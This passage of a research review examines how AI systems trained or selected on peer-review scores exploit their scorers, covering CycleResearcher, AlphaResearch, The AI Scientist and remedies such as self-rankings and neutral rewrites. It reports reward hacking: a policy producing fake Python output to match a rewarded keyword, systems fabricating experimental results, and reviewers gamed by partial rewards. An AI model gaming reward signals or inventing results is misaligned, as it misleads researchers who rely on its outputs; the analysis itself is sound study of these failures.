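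Accepting wrong answers that shared a recognisable feature did much more harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" counted as correct, accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to under 1%, because the policy began writing Python-like code with made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic. In further tests with three-word phrases, the outcome depended on how often the policy already used the phrase and on whether answers containing it tended to be right.

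The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A scorer that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the second made fewer mistakes at the start. For peer review, this suggests asking whether a trait that reviewers overvalue can coexist with good research. Good research can be clearly written, but it may not be compatible with a habit of choosing easy benchmarks to get impressive numbers.

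In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies and similarly concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When random error does lasting damage

Reviewers' random errors average out if every paper gets a fresh review. But a reward model learns from a fixed set of reviews and then always gives the same text the same score. Any random errors it learned become repeatable, so a policy can exploit them just as it exploits a bias.

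More training data reduces this problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated optimisation as picking the best of many normally distributed options with the help of *M* comparisons. If *K* is the KL divergence from the original policy, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of quality, and *p* the share of options relevant to a given request, the gain in quality is at most

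$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With *p* at 1%, for example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. Past that limit, moving the policy further from its starting point can't help. The limit is the same whether or not the comparisons are noisy. A law of this general shape fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. But in this theory, the comparisons reflect only quality and noise. If reviewers share a bias, the reward model will also learn that bias more accurately from more reviews.

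The training method can also turn a delay into a permanent loss. With accept-or-reject labels, random errors shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad papers by the factor *J*, but they don't shrink a KL penalty. At a *J* of 0.35, the penalty is nearly three times as strong relative to the useful part of the reward, and the policy settles closer to where it began. With a fixed training budget, a delayed policy may also never catch up. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, with both a penalty and a fixed budget, random errors reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, although another part of the setup may explain some of that loss.

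Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, so even random error that averages zero can change what the policy learns most about. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, but random error has a standard deviation of 1 for papers on one topic and 3 for papers on another. The quality signal is then divided by about 1.4 for the first topic and 3.2 for the second, so the policy learns more than twice as much from the topic on which reviewers agree more.

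Some errors that look random are systematic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that wrong labels lowered accuracy by 8–10%, which seems to contradict the finding that noise mostly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi point out that these labels came from the model's own mistakes, so training reinforced those mistakes. Averaging over several AI judges also helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

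Errors can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a scorer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A reward model may therefore be less accurate on an improved policy's papers than it was on last year's conference papers.

An improvement during training doesn't prove that the reward was any good. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved, and contamination of the test data is one possible explanation.

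### When reviewers adapt too

So far the bias has stayed fixed while the policy changed. In reality, reviewers respond to the papers they receive. The game by Liu and colleagues between authors, who either write for acceptance or explore, and reviewers, who either check carefully or judge superficially, shows how the two sides could make each other worse. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work. Their main example uses these numbers:

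| Author's strategy | Cost | Chance of acceptance, careful review | Chance of acceptance, superficial review | Payoff, careful review | Payoff, superficial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write for acceptance | 0.1 | 45% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Explore | 0.2 | 65% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Exploring pays better when all reviewers are careful. Because it costs more, writing for acceptance becomes the better choice once a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers, for their part, do better by skimming once half of the authors write for acceptance. Both groups gradually copy whichever strategy pays more. If *x* is the share of authors writing for acceptance and *y* the share of superficial reviews,

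$$\dot x = x(1-x)(-0.1+0.4y), \qquad \dot y=\rho\,y(1-y)(-0.2+0.4x)$$

where $\rho$ is how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors. Below both thresholds, the two shares fall to zero. Above both, they rise to 100%. When only one threshold has been crossed, the groups at first move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which side of a boundary they started. The boundary runs through the point where both groups are indifferent, at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.25.

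For example, suppose 40% of authors write for acceptance and both groups adapt equally fast. Solving Liu and colleagues' equation then gives a boundary of about 34% superficial reviews. A field that starts with 30% superficial reviews returns to careful reviewing, while one that starts with 40% ends up with no careful reviews.

The venue accepts 65% of papers in both outcomes, so acceptance statistics would not differ between them. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted paper written for acceptance is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, so the scientific value per submission drops from 0.65 to 0.39. This loss depends on the assumed value. If the relative value were 1.2, everyone would behave the same way, but the superficial outcome would be better, at 0.78.

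The numbers are illustrative, and the game doesn't limit how many papers are accepted, as most venues do. When Liu and colleagues added a limit, one starting point led to a mixture in which nearly all reviews were careful but about a quarter of authors still wrote for acceptance. If reviewers' incentives don't depend on what authors submit, both starting points tested lead back to careful reviewing. The danger therefore depends on whether a large number of papers written for acceptance makes reviewers less careful, which nobody has measured.

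### Reviews that models help write

A developer who retrains a reward model on recent reviews will pick up any such changes in reviewing. Recent reviews also contain more text written by language models. Gartenberg and colleagues ran an AI detector on 10,389 reviews for *Organization Science* and found that over 30% of recent ones showed some AI use. They also compared reviews of the same manuscript, controlling for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing emphasised theory more and data less, and reviews written mostly by AI covered a narrower range of topics than human ones.

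A study of peer review in management found little evidence that AI use in reviews affected whether editors rejected a manuscript, but the estimate is imprecise. Moving from entirely human-written to entirely AI-written reviews could have done anything from lowering the chance of rejection by about 9 percentage points to raising it by 15. Editors may also have ignored these reviews, which would protect a reward model trained on decisions but not one trained on the reviews. Management journals also differ from machine learning conferences. The best evidence for those conferences is the ICML experiment, in which the policy on AI use had almost no effect on average scores.

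The average score can stay the same while the features that earn high scores change. Suppose models write 30% of reviews and give 0.3 points more to papers that emphasise their comparisons, which is about the effect Li and colleagues measured in AI reviewers, while human reviewers give such papers nothing extra. The average label for these papers then rises by 0.09 points. That is tiny next to the random error in a single review, but averaging over thousands of reviews would not remove it, and a policy could gain it on every paper by emphasising comparisons.

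If models from the same family write both the papers and the reviews, the labels may also favour that family's style. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high compared with reward models from another family. Training did not widen this gap, so a shared origin seems to give a policy a fixed advantage without making the reward model easier to exploit. They tested only small models on everyday requests. Reviewing research may be different, because a policy and a reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge could miss the same errors.

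## What systems trained or selected on review scores have produced

A system's score can rise because its research improved or because its output has more of what the scorer overrates. To tell which happened, someone has to judge the output by a standard the system wasn't optimised for, and few developers have arranged this.

### CycleResearcher's training

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write machine learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to score them. CycleReviewer has 123 billion parameters and learned from the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. Given a paper, it writes several reviews, starting with the harshest, and averages their overall ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

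The writing model, CycleResearcher, comes in sizes of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 12,696 accepted papers. It starts from a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining the paper and writing it. After that came rounds of preference training:

1. Weng and colleagues gave the model reference lists from recent preprints, using a third of their 4,152 lists in each round.
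2. The model wrote three drafts for each list.
3. CycleReviewer scored the drafts.
4. The drafts with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair, and the middle one dropped out.
5. After training on these pairs, the updated model wrote the drafts for the next round.

If $y_w$ is the better draft, $y_l$ the worse one and $\pi$ the probability the model gives to a draft, training minimises

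$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l)-\gamma\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ stops long drafts from losing just because they contain more words, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better draft should win. The last term rewards the model for reproducing the better draft. Without it, the papers became repetitive and full of errors, and their average score fell to 4.91, from 5.12 before preference training.

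Weng and colleagues state that they had the model invent its experimental results to save time. Training therefore couldn't reward better evidence. A higher score could reflect a better idea, a better experimental plan, clearer prose or more impressive made-up numbers, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. CycleReviewer is probably not unusual in accepting invented results. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, BadScientist, in which fabricated papers scored high enough for acceptance in adversarial tests.

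| Papers | Average score from CycleReviewer |
|---|---|
| Accepted by major conferences | 5.69 |
| Human preprints from September 2024 | 5.24 |
| CycleResearcher-12B before preference training | 5.12 |
| After preference training without repeated rounds | 5.21 |
| After the full preference training | 5.36 |
| Best of 100 drafts after training | 7.02 |

Training raised the score by 0.24 points, and selection raised it by another 1.66, about seven times as much. The larger models did no better. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 5.38, and the largest scored 5.15.

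### Whether CycleReviewer is more accurate than a human reviewer

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer predicts a paper's score with 26.89% less error than an individual human reviewer. They measured both CycleReviewer's prediction and one human reviewer's rating against the average rating from the paper's other reviewers. In their table, the mean absolute error is 0.92 for CycleReviewer and 1.16 for the human, a reduction of only 21%. The mean squared errors are 1.43 and 2.34.

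A single reviewer is easy to beat on this measure, because one person's rating contains a lot of random error. Even a model that gave every paper the same average score might do it. Suppose one review has reliability *r* and the comparison uses the average of *k* other reviews. The squared error of that constant guess, as a share of a single reviewer's, is

$$\frac{\dfrac{r}{1-r}+\dfrac1k}{1+\dfrac1k}$$

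If reliability is 0.33, as estimated for ICLR 2025, and each paper has two or three other reviewers, the constant guess would have 0.66 or 0.62 times the squared error of a single reviewer. That is a squared error of about 1.5, almost as low as CycleReviewer's 1.43. CycleReviewer's lower error is therefore not evidence that it judges papers better than a person does.

Weng and colleagues show that CycleReviewer's scores vary about as much as the reviewers' own, so it isn't simply predicting the average score for every paper. With equal spreads, its squared error of 1.43 implies a correlation of about 0.5 with the other reviewers' average, while a perfect predictor would reach at most 0.7 to 0.8. CycleReviewer predicted 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

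Some of that 74% accuracy may come from the papers' format leaking the decision. Weng and colleagues used a paper's LaTeX source if they could get it from arXiv, and otherwise converted the PDF to a different format. If accepted papers were more often on arXiv, the format would help reveal the decision, as leftover LaTeX did in DeepReview's data. This would raise CycleReviewer's measured accuracy without helping it choose between three drafts in the same format.

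### A second reviewer model

To check whether CycleResearcher had merely learned to exploit CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues trained another reward model on the 782 papers they had set aside for testing. It gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from CycleReviewer. They conclude that the system learned genuine research capabilities. (They give the difference as 0.14, but that is the gap between the lowest simulated ratings. The averages differ by 0.07.)

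This is weak evidence. Both reward models started from the same language model and learned from reviews of the same conference in the same year, so they probably share many biases. Baumann and colleagues found that even AI reviewers from different developers agree more with each other than with people. The average rating in the second model's training data was 5.53, so a model that had learned almost nothing would still have given scores near 5.3. Most importantly, the second model didn't score CycleResearcher's papers from before preference training. Most of the improvement would have carried over to the second model if it had also given those papers 5.12, but none would have if it had given them 5.29.

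A reviewer from another developer is a somewhat better test. *FARS* used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer to score the public papers of seven automated research systems. None of CycleResearcher's papers reached the acceptance threshold of 6, although CycleReviewer had accepted about a third of the system's output. *FARS* presents one of the systems compared, and that system came first, with 1.8% of its papers reaching the threshold. The result shows that CycleReviewer's verdicts don't transfer to the other reviewer, but it doesn't show why, because the two reviewers may also differ in strictness.

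### What human experts thought of the papers

Weng and colleagues also asked three experts in language processing to score papers by ICLR's guidelines. Each expert read ten papers by CycleResearcher-12B, each selected as the best of 100, and ten by an earlier system, The AI Scientist. The table compares the experts' scores with CycleReviewer's. It also includes accepted papers written by humans, whose human scores come from ICLR 2024.

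| Papers | CycleReviewer | Human reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted human papers | 5.69 | 6.4 | −0.7 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| CycleResearcher-12B, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 | +2.2 |

CycleReviewer placed the selected papers well above accepted human ones. The experts placed them below even the average ICLR submission, which got 5.5.

Some of the 2.2-point difference could be because these three experts were harsh, or because CycleReviewer is generous to AI-written papers in general. The difference for The AI Scientist, which didn't train against CycleReviewer, gives an estimate of both effects. Subtracting it leaves 1.5 points, almost as much as the 1.66 points that selection added. This suggests that most of the gain from selection existed only in CycleReviewer's scores, although training against CycleReviewer could also have contributed to the difference.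 The estimate is very rough, since it relies on a few dozen ratings, and CycleReviewer and the experts may not have scored exactly the same papers.

AI reviewers often give higher scores than human reviewers, even when nobody has optimised against them. The Stanford reviewer gave FARS's papers an average of 5.00, while human experts gave them 3.23. For papers submitted to ICLR, Baumann and colleagues report averages of 7.3 from GPT, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from human reviewers. A gap between AI and human scores therefore does not by itself prove that a system has exploited the reviewer. General leniency is a less convincing explanation for the gap in CycleResearcher's case, because CycleReviewer scored accepted human papers too low.

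The experts gave CycleResearcher's papers a higher soundness score (2.6 out of 4) than The AI Scientist's (2.2), even though CycleResearcher had invented its results and The AI Scientist had run its experiments. The experts read only the main text, so they could judge an experiment's design but not whether it had been run. Rewarding a policy for such soundness scores would therefore do little to encourage it to run experiments.

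Experts did not score papers CycleResearcher wrote before preference training or a random sample of its output, so their score of 4.8 can't show what effect training had on the papers' quality. It only shows that the final system's papers, after heavy selection, scored higher than The AI Scientist's and lower than typical conference submissions.

### AlphaResearch as a filter

AlphaResearch, the system by Yu and colleagues that scores ideas with a model trained on ICLR reviews, uses the scores more cautiously, relying on them only to choose which ideas to test. It judges progress by the measured performance of the resulting programs, so an idea that is merely well phrased can waste some computation but can't become the final result.

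AlphaResearch produced real results, beating the human record on two of eight mathematical problems. In both, the goal is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With 26 circles it reached 2.636, compared with 2.634 for the human record and 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind. With 32 circles it reached 2.939, compared with 2.936 for the human record and 2.937 for AlphaEvolve. It fell slightly short of the human record on four problems and only matched its starting point on the other two.

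Whether the review scores helped is less clear. Of the 151 ideas that the filter rejected in the circle-packing test, 71.5% failed to execute. Yu and colleagues note that this is close to the reward model's 72% accuracy on ICLR papers, and take it as evidence that the model's judgement generalises. But they also report that only 28.9% of circle-packing ideas executed successfully. Their wording slightly favours reading this as the share of ideas that passed the filter. In that case, 71.1% of those ideas failed too, and the filter did no better than discarding ideas at random. If it is the share of all ideas, only about 54% of the ideas that passed the filter failed, and the filter was useful.

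On three of four problems, AlphaResearch improved faster than ShinkaEvolve, which filters programs by the novelty of their code. The two systems also differ in other ways, including AlphaResearch's separate step of writing down an idea before coding it. AlphaResearch's ideas got higher predicted ratings than those of an agent guided only by execution, but this comparison is circular because the reward model that predicted the ratings also guided AlphaResearch. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising review scores may not produce more useful research.

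### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist uses general-purpose language models without training them on review scores. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the system and its Automated Reviewer in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*. The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews, then combines them into a decision as an area chair would.

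The Automated Reviewer reportedly performs about as well as people, with a balanced accuracy of 69% compared with 66%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measures how well one committee's decisions predicted another's on the same papers.

| | NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
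|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Accepted papers it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accuracy of rejecting every paper | – | 65% | 56% |

The Automated Reviewer and the committee have similar balanced accuracies but make opposite mistakes. The committee turned down many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepts nearly half of the papers that ICLR rejected. That is a serious flaw in a filter for AI-generated papers, because most of them are likely to be weak. If 5% of a system's papers deserved acceptance and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the papers that the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 13% for the committee. A developer could set a stricter threshold, but these figures don't show how well the reviewer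 would do with one.

The Automated Reviewer also has a higher F1 score, 0.62 compared with 0.49. F1 reflects both the share of accepted papers that a reviewer identifies and the share of the reviewer's acceptances that are correct, so it tends to be higher when the acceptance rate is higher. ICLR accepted 35% of the papers in the 2017–2024 sample, and NeurIPS accepted about 26% of those with decisions. At 26%, with the same error rates, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would be 0.53. Most of its advantage therefore comes from the higher acceptance rate in its sample. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact because the papers differ.

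Matching a committee is also easier than it sounds, since *PaperScorer*'s method puts the ceiling for the best possible predictor at roughly 76–80%. For the Automated Reviewer, the ICLR 2025 result is safer to cite because o4-mini couldn't have seen those decisions in training. Baumann and colleagues found something similar for AI reviewers on 8,015 papers. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, AI scores ranked the accepted paper higher 71% of the time, compared with 82% for human scores, which had an advantage because the area chairs had used them to decide.

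Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to track The AI Scientist's progress and found that newer language models and more computation led to higher scores. The increase could reflect better research, but newer models also write better, and the scores don't show how much of the increase comes from each.

### The workshop paper

In the AI Scientist's best-known result, human reviewers scored one of its papers above the average acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR 2025. The team had submitted three papers the system had generated, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. The highest-scoring of the three received 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and the other two scored below the threshold.

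The team selected these papers by hand, keeping the most promising outputs at each stage and checking that the code ran and implemented the idea. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a system optimises review scores. It does show that an AI system with human selection could write a paper that reviewers found good enough for a workshop.

The workshop accepted 70% of its papers, compared with 32% for the main conference. Three independent submissions, each with a 70% chance, would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time. The paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers skipped the final review, which could still have led to rejection, because the team had agreed to withdraw the paper. The team's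 own reviewers judged that none of the three submissions was good enough for the main conference. They also found embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

The most informative test of a research idea is to carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea in language processing. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had already scored the ideas in an earlier study.

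| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.9 points on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, while the human ideas held steady. On the overall score, the AI ideas lost 2.0 points and the human ideas lost 0.6. The difference between the drops was statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower than the human ones, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance.

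Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they saw the results and also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing requirements. Some AI ideas were too ambitious to carry out in three months. Six of them included evaluations by human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusion. Quality of execution is unlikely to explain the result, because reviewers rated the code and the faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

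Scores before the experiments barely predicted scores afterwards. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ones. The 95% interval for the 24 AI ideas runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. Noise in both sets of scores would also weaken the measured correlation.

Nobody had trained the idea generator on reviews, so the drop shows only that a policy could exploit such a reward, not that one did. A developer who rewarded ideas by experts' first impressions, such as the expert ratings in *LDC*, would have favoured the AI ideas by 0.8 points overall, an advantage that disappeared once people carried out the ideas. The study covers one field, mostly ideas about prompting, and a model that is now old. Newer models may be better at telling which ideas will work.

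### Whether any of these systems learned polish

None of these results shows that training on review scores taught a system polish instead of substance. Showing that would require human scores for papers from before and after training, and a separate check of whether the research had improved. CycleResearcher comes closest, because its papers lost most of their advantage when people scored them. But the lost advantage could have come from polished writing, attractive invented results, or the selection of papers whose scores were too high because of ordinary errors.

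Experts scored CycleResearcher's papers higher for presentation (2.8) than for contribution (2.2). The AI Scientist's papers had an even larger gap, 2.6 compared with 1.8, without any training on review scores. The gap probably comes from the underlying language models, which write fluently regardless of later training. Weng and colleagues do warn, though, that CycleResearcher might learn superficial features of writing that CycleReviewer overrates.

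They also print an example paper for which another AI system ran real experiments. It reads like a normal conference paper, but some of its claims contradict its own tables. It says that weight decay, a common way to prevent overfitting, improved validation accuracy, but in the table accuracy falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. It also says that one initialisation method gave the smallest gap between training and validation loss, but in the table that method has the largest. A single example can't show that training caused these errors, since a model without that training could make the same ones.

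*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, compares CycleResearcher's score of 5.36 with 5.69 for accepted papers and suggests that surface fluency is no longer the only bottleneck. That may be true, but both scores come from CycleReviewer, so they are poor evidence for it. The survey also describes APRES, which finds criteria that predict citations and revises papers to meet them. Human experts preferred the revised papers 79% of the time. This is better evidence than CycleReviewer's scores that optimising a learned score can produce papers people like, but it doesn't show that the research itself improved.

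Newer evidence about complete papers mostly fits the pattern but doesn't explain it. *MLReplicate* (2026) sent 37 AI-generated papers to three automated reviewers, then gave the ten accepted papers to human reviewers, who were markedly more critical. Selecting papers on noisy scores would produce some of that difference even if the automated reviewers had no bias towards polish.

Some developers now train idea generators on other rewards. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) uses predicted citation impact, and *TIGER* scores a neutrally reworded version of each idea so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. Rewording deals with only one of the problems that Si and colleagues found, because a plainly worded idea can still require an experiment that nobody can afford or a method that turns out not to work.

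## Ways to make review scores a safer reward

The faults in review scores have different causes, so no single remedy fixes them all. Removing hype from a paper, for example, won't expose a bug in its code. How researchers tested a remedy also matters, because a scorer that does well on a fixed set of past papers can still fail once a policy starts to exploit its mistakes.

| Fault | Remedy | Tests so far |
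|---|---|---|
| Random error | More reviews per paper | Fixed data |
| Random error | Comparisons instead of scores | Training an idea generator, but not against ordinary scores |
| Random error | Authors' rankings of their own papers | Fixed data |
| Effect of presentation | Scoring a neutral rewrite | Training an idea generator |
| Shallow checking | Rewarding only soundness | Training a reviewer, not a writer |
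| Shallow checking | Giving the scorer code and records | Fixed data |
| Limited foresight | Adding citations to reviews | Training a reviewer, not a writer |
| Limited foresight | Replacing reviews with citations | Training an idea generator |
| Over-optimisation | Limiting how far the policy moves | Training, mostly outside research |
| Over-optimisation | Refreshing the reward model | No known test on research |
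| Over-optimisation | A human panel never used for training | No known before-and-after test on research |

A developer can combine any of these with results-blind review, separate criterion scores or a reward that levels off at a pass mark.

### More reviews and comparisons

If one review has a reliability of 0.31, averaging six reviews per paper instead of three raises the reliability of the score from 0.575 to 0.73. Suppose again that a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 papers and that half of what reviewers agree on is bias. The extra reviews would raise the gain in quality from 1.34 to 1.52 standard deviations. Adding more reviews could not raise it above 1.77, because averaging doesn't remove bias that reviewers share.

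If the reviews are for training a reward model, it is usually better to spread them over more papers. Suppose a developer can afford *N* reviews and gives each paper *k* of them. Each label contains random error with variance *e*/*k*, plus variation *u* that the model can't predict from the text. The uncertainty in what the model learns is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{u+e/k}{N/k}=\frac{e+ku}{N}$$

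This is smallest when *k* is 1, because training on many papers averages out the errors. Several reviews per paper are more useful for choosing among a few finished papers.

Asking reviewers to compare papers removes the error caused by differences in harshness, because a reviewer who takes a point off every paper still ranks them in the same order. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on their work on ICML scores, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) support collecting such rankings from reviewers. The gain would probably be small, since differences in harshness explained little of the variation in scores at NeurIPS 2014.

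Reward models should be trained on pairs of papers from the same topic and year. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% across 146 topics. Among 2026 papers with a mean score of about 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. These differences don't prove that any topic gets unfair scores.

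Automated scorers don't always do better when they compare papers. Swiss Economics' *Kurate Paper Rankings*, which evaluates a commercial paper-screening tool, found that scoring each paper separately consistently beat two comparison-based methods.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, but they have an obvious interest in praising them. The isotonic mechanism, which Weijie Su proposed in 2021, asks them only to rank their own submissions from best to worst. It then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that order. If $y_i$ is the average review score of the paper the author ranked *i*th, the adjusted scores $r_i$ minimise

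$$\sum_i (y_i-r_i)^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad r_1\ge r_2\ge\dots\ge r_n$$

Suppose an author ranks three papers A, B, C.

| Paper | Reviewers' average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Reviewers scored B above A, which contradicts the author's ranking, so both get the average of their two scores, which is 6. C is already in the right place. If C had scored 6.5, it would have been above that average, and all three would have got 6.17.

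Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own submissions, covering 2,592 papers. They picked one review score for each paper at random, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19–23% (from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07), depending on how they combined rankings from co-authors. The gain would probably be smaller for the averages of three or four reviews that conferences use, because these contain less random error to remove.

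Some of the improvement may also come from averaging rather than from what authors know. When scores are very noisy, averaging two papers' scores often brings both closer to the truth. In a rough calculation for an author with two unrelated papers and a single-review reliability of 0.31, even a random ranking would reduce this error by about 9%. The rankings did contain some information, since before the authors replied, papers they ranked first averaged 4.80 and those they ranked last averaged 4.50.

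Su and colleagues define the true score as the average that a very large number of reviewers would give, so their test can't show whether the mechanism corrects a bias reviewers share. The link between rankings and citations is better evidence that authors know something reviewers miss. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 first among their own submissions.

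The mechanism gives authors a reason to rank honestly under certain assumptions about what they want, but an author who wants as many acceptances as possible can do better by lying. Suppose reviewers give A an 8, B a 5 and C a 3, and the conference accepts papers with at least a 6. An honest ranking gets only A accepted. If the author ranks B above A, the mechanism averages their scores to 6.5 and both are accepted. The 2023 rankings had no consequences, and only 59.4% of authors said they would probably have given the same rankings if there had been any.

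ICML used the rankings more cautiously in 2026. Area chairs learned roughly how far a paper's adjusted score was from its original score, but not whether it was higher or lower. They could then reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. In May, Su and colleagues described a randomised experiment at the conference and expected to report results later in the year.

A developer could ask an AI system to rank its own papers, since the system may have records of failed runs that reviewers never see. But if the reward depended on how many papers passed a threshold, the policy could learn the same trick as the author above. It could also add throwaway papers at the bottom of its ranking. A throwaway paper can't lower the adjusted scores of the papers above it, and can raise them if it gets a high score by luck.

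### Scoring a neutral rewrite

To reduce the effect of writing style on scores, *TIGER* instructs a language model to rewrite each research idea in plain wording, removing hype and unsupported certainty without changing the science. The reward model scores only this rewrite. Another model reads the original idea and subtracts up to one point each for weaknesses in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Badly formatted and very long ideas also lose points.

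The researchers tested this during reinforcement learning. They trained one policy with the full system and others with one part removed, then had GPT-5.6 Terra choose between their ideas for the same 76 requests. The reward model had been trained on Terra's own ratings.

| Part removed | Full system preferred | Reduced system preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |
| Reward model | 51 | 25 |
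| Quality penalties | 69 | 7 |

The full system won 59% of its comparisons with the version without rewriting (95% interval about 48% to 70%), so the benefit could be due to chance. The quality penalties clearly mattered more. The test may underestimate the benefit of rewriting. If the policy without it learned more persuasive wording, that wording could also have influenced Terra's choices. Both policies also had instructions to avoid promotional language, which left less hype for the rewriter to remove.

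A rewriter can introduce errors, such as dropping an important qualification or making a confused idea sound clearer than it was. *TIGER* recommends further checks on whether rewriting preserves content. Rewriting a full paper would also be harder than rewriting a short idea. The policy would still need a small separate reward for clarity.

### Rewarding soundness and checking the records

Ryu and colleagues trained an AI reviewer, PaperCritic, to find faults that threaten a paper's main claims and to ignore how interesting or well written the paper is. Models check each criticism separately. Precision *P* is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are both correct and serious. Recall *R* is the share of known serious faults that the review covers. The reward combines them:

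$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three of a review's four criticisms are correct and serious, and the review covers three of six known faults, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 60%.

The 4-billion-parameter version of PaperCritic averaged an F1 of 45.1% on 100 ICLR papers, compared with 39.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 23.7% for the best model of the same size trained by more conventional methods. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and did the grading, but PaperCritic kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded instead. In a small test, five of seven experts preferred its review to one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

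Removing one part of the reward led the model to exploit the rest. Without the reward for coverage, precision rose to 65.0% but recall fell to 10.3%, which suggests that the model learned to make only safe criticisms. Without the check on correctness, recall stayed at 53.0% but precision fell to 13.1%.

Nobody seems to have trained a paper-writing system using PaperCritic's reviews as the reward. The obvious design would subtract points for each correct and serious criticism. But a paper with few claims gives a reviewer little to criticise, so the policy could learn to write sound, trivial papers. The developer would need a separate reward for contribution.

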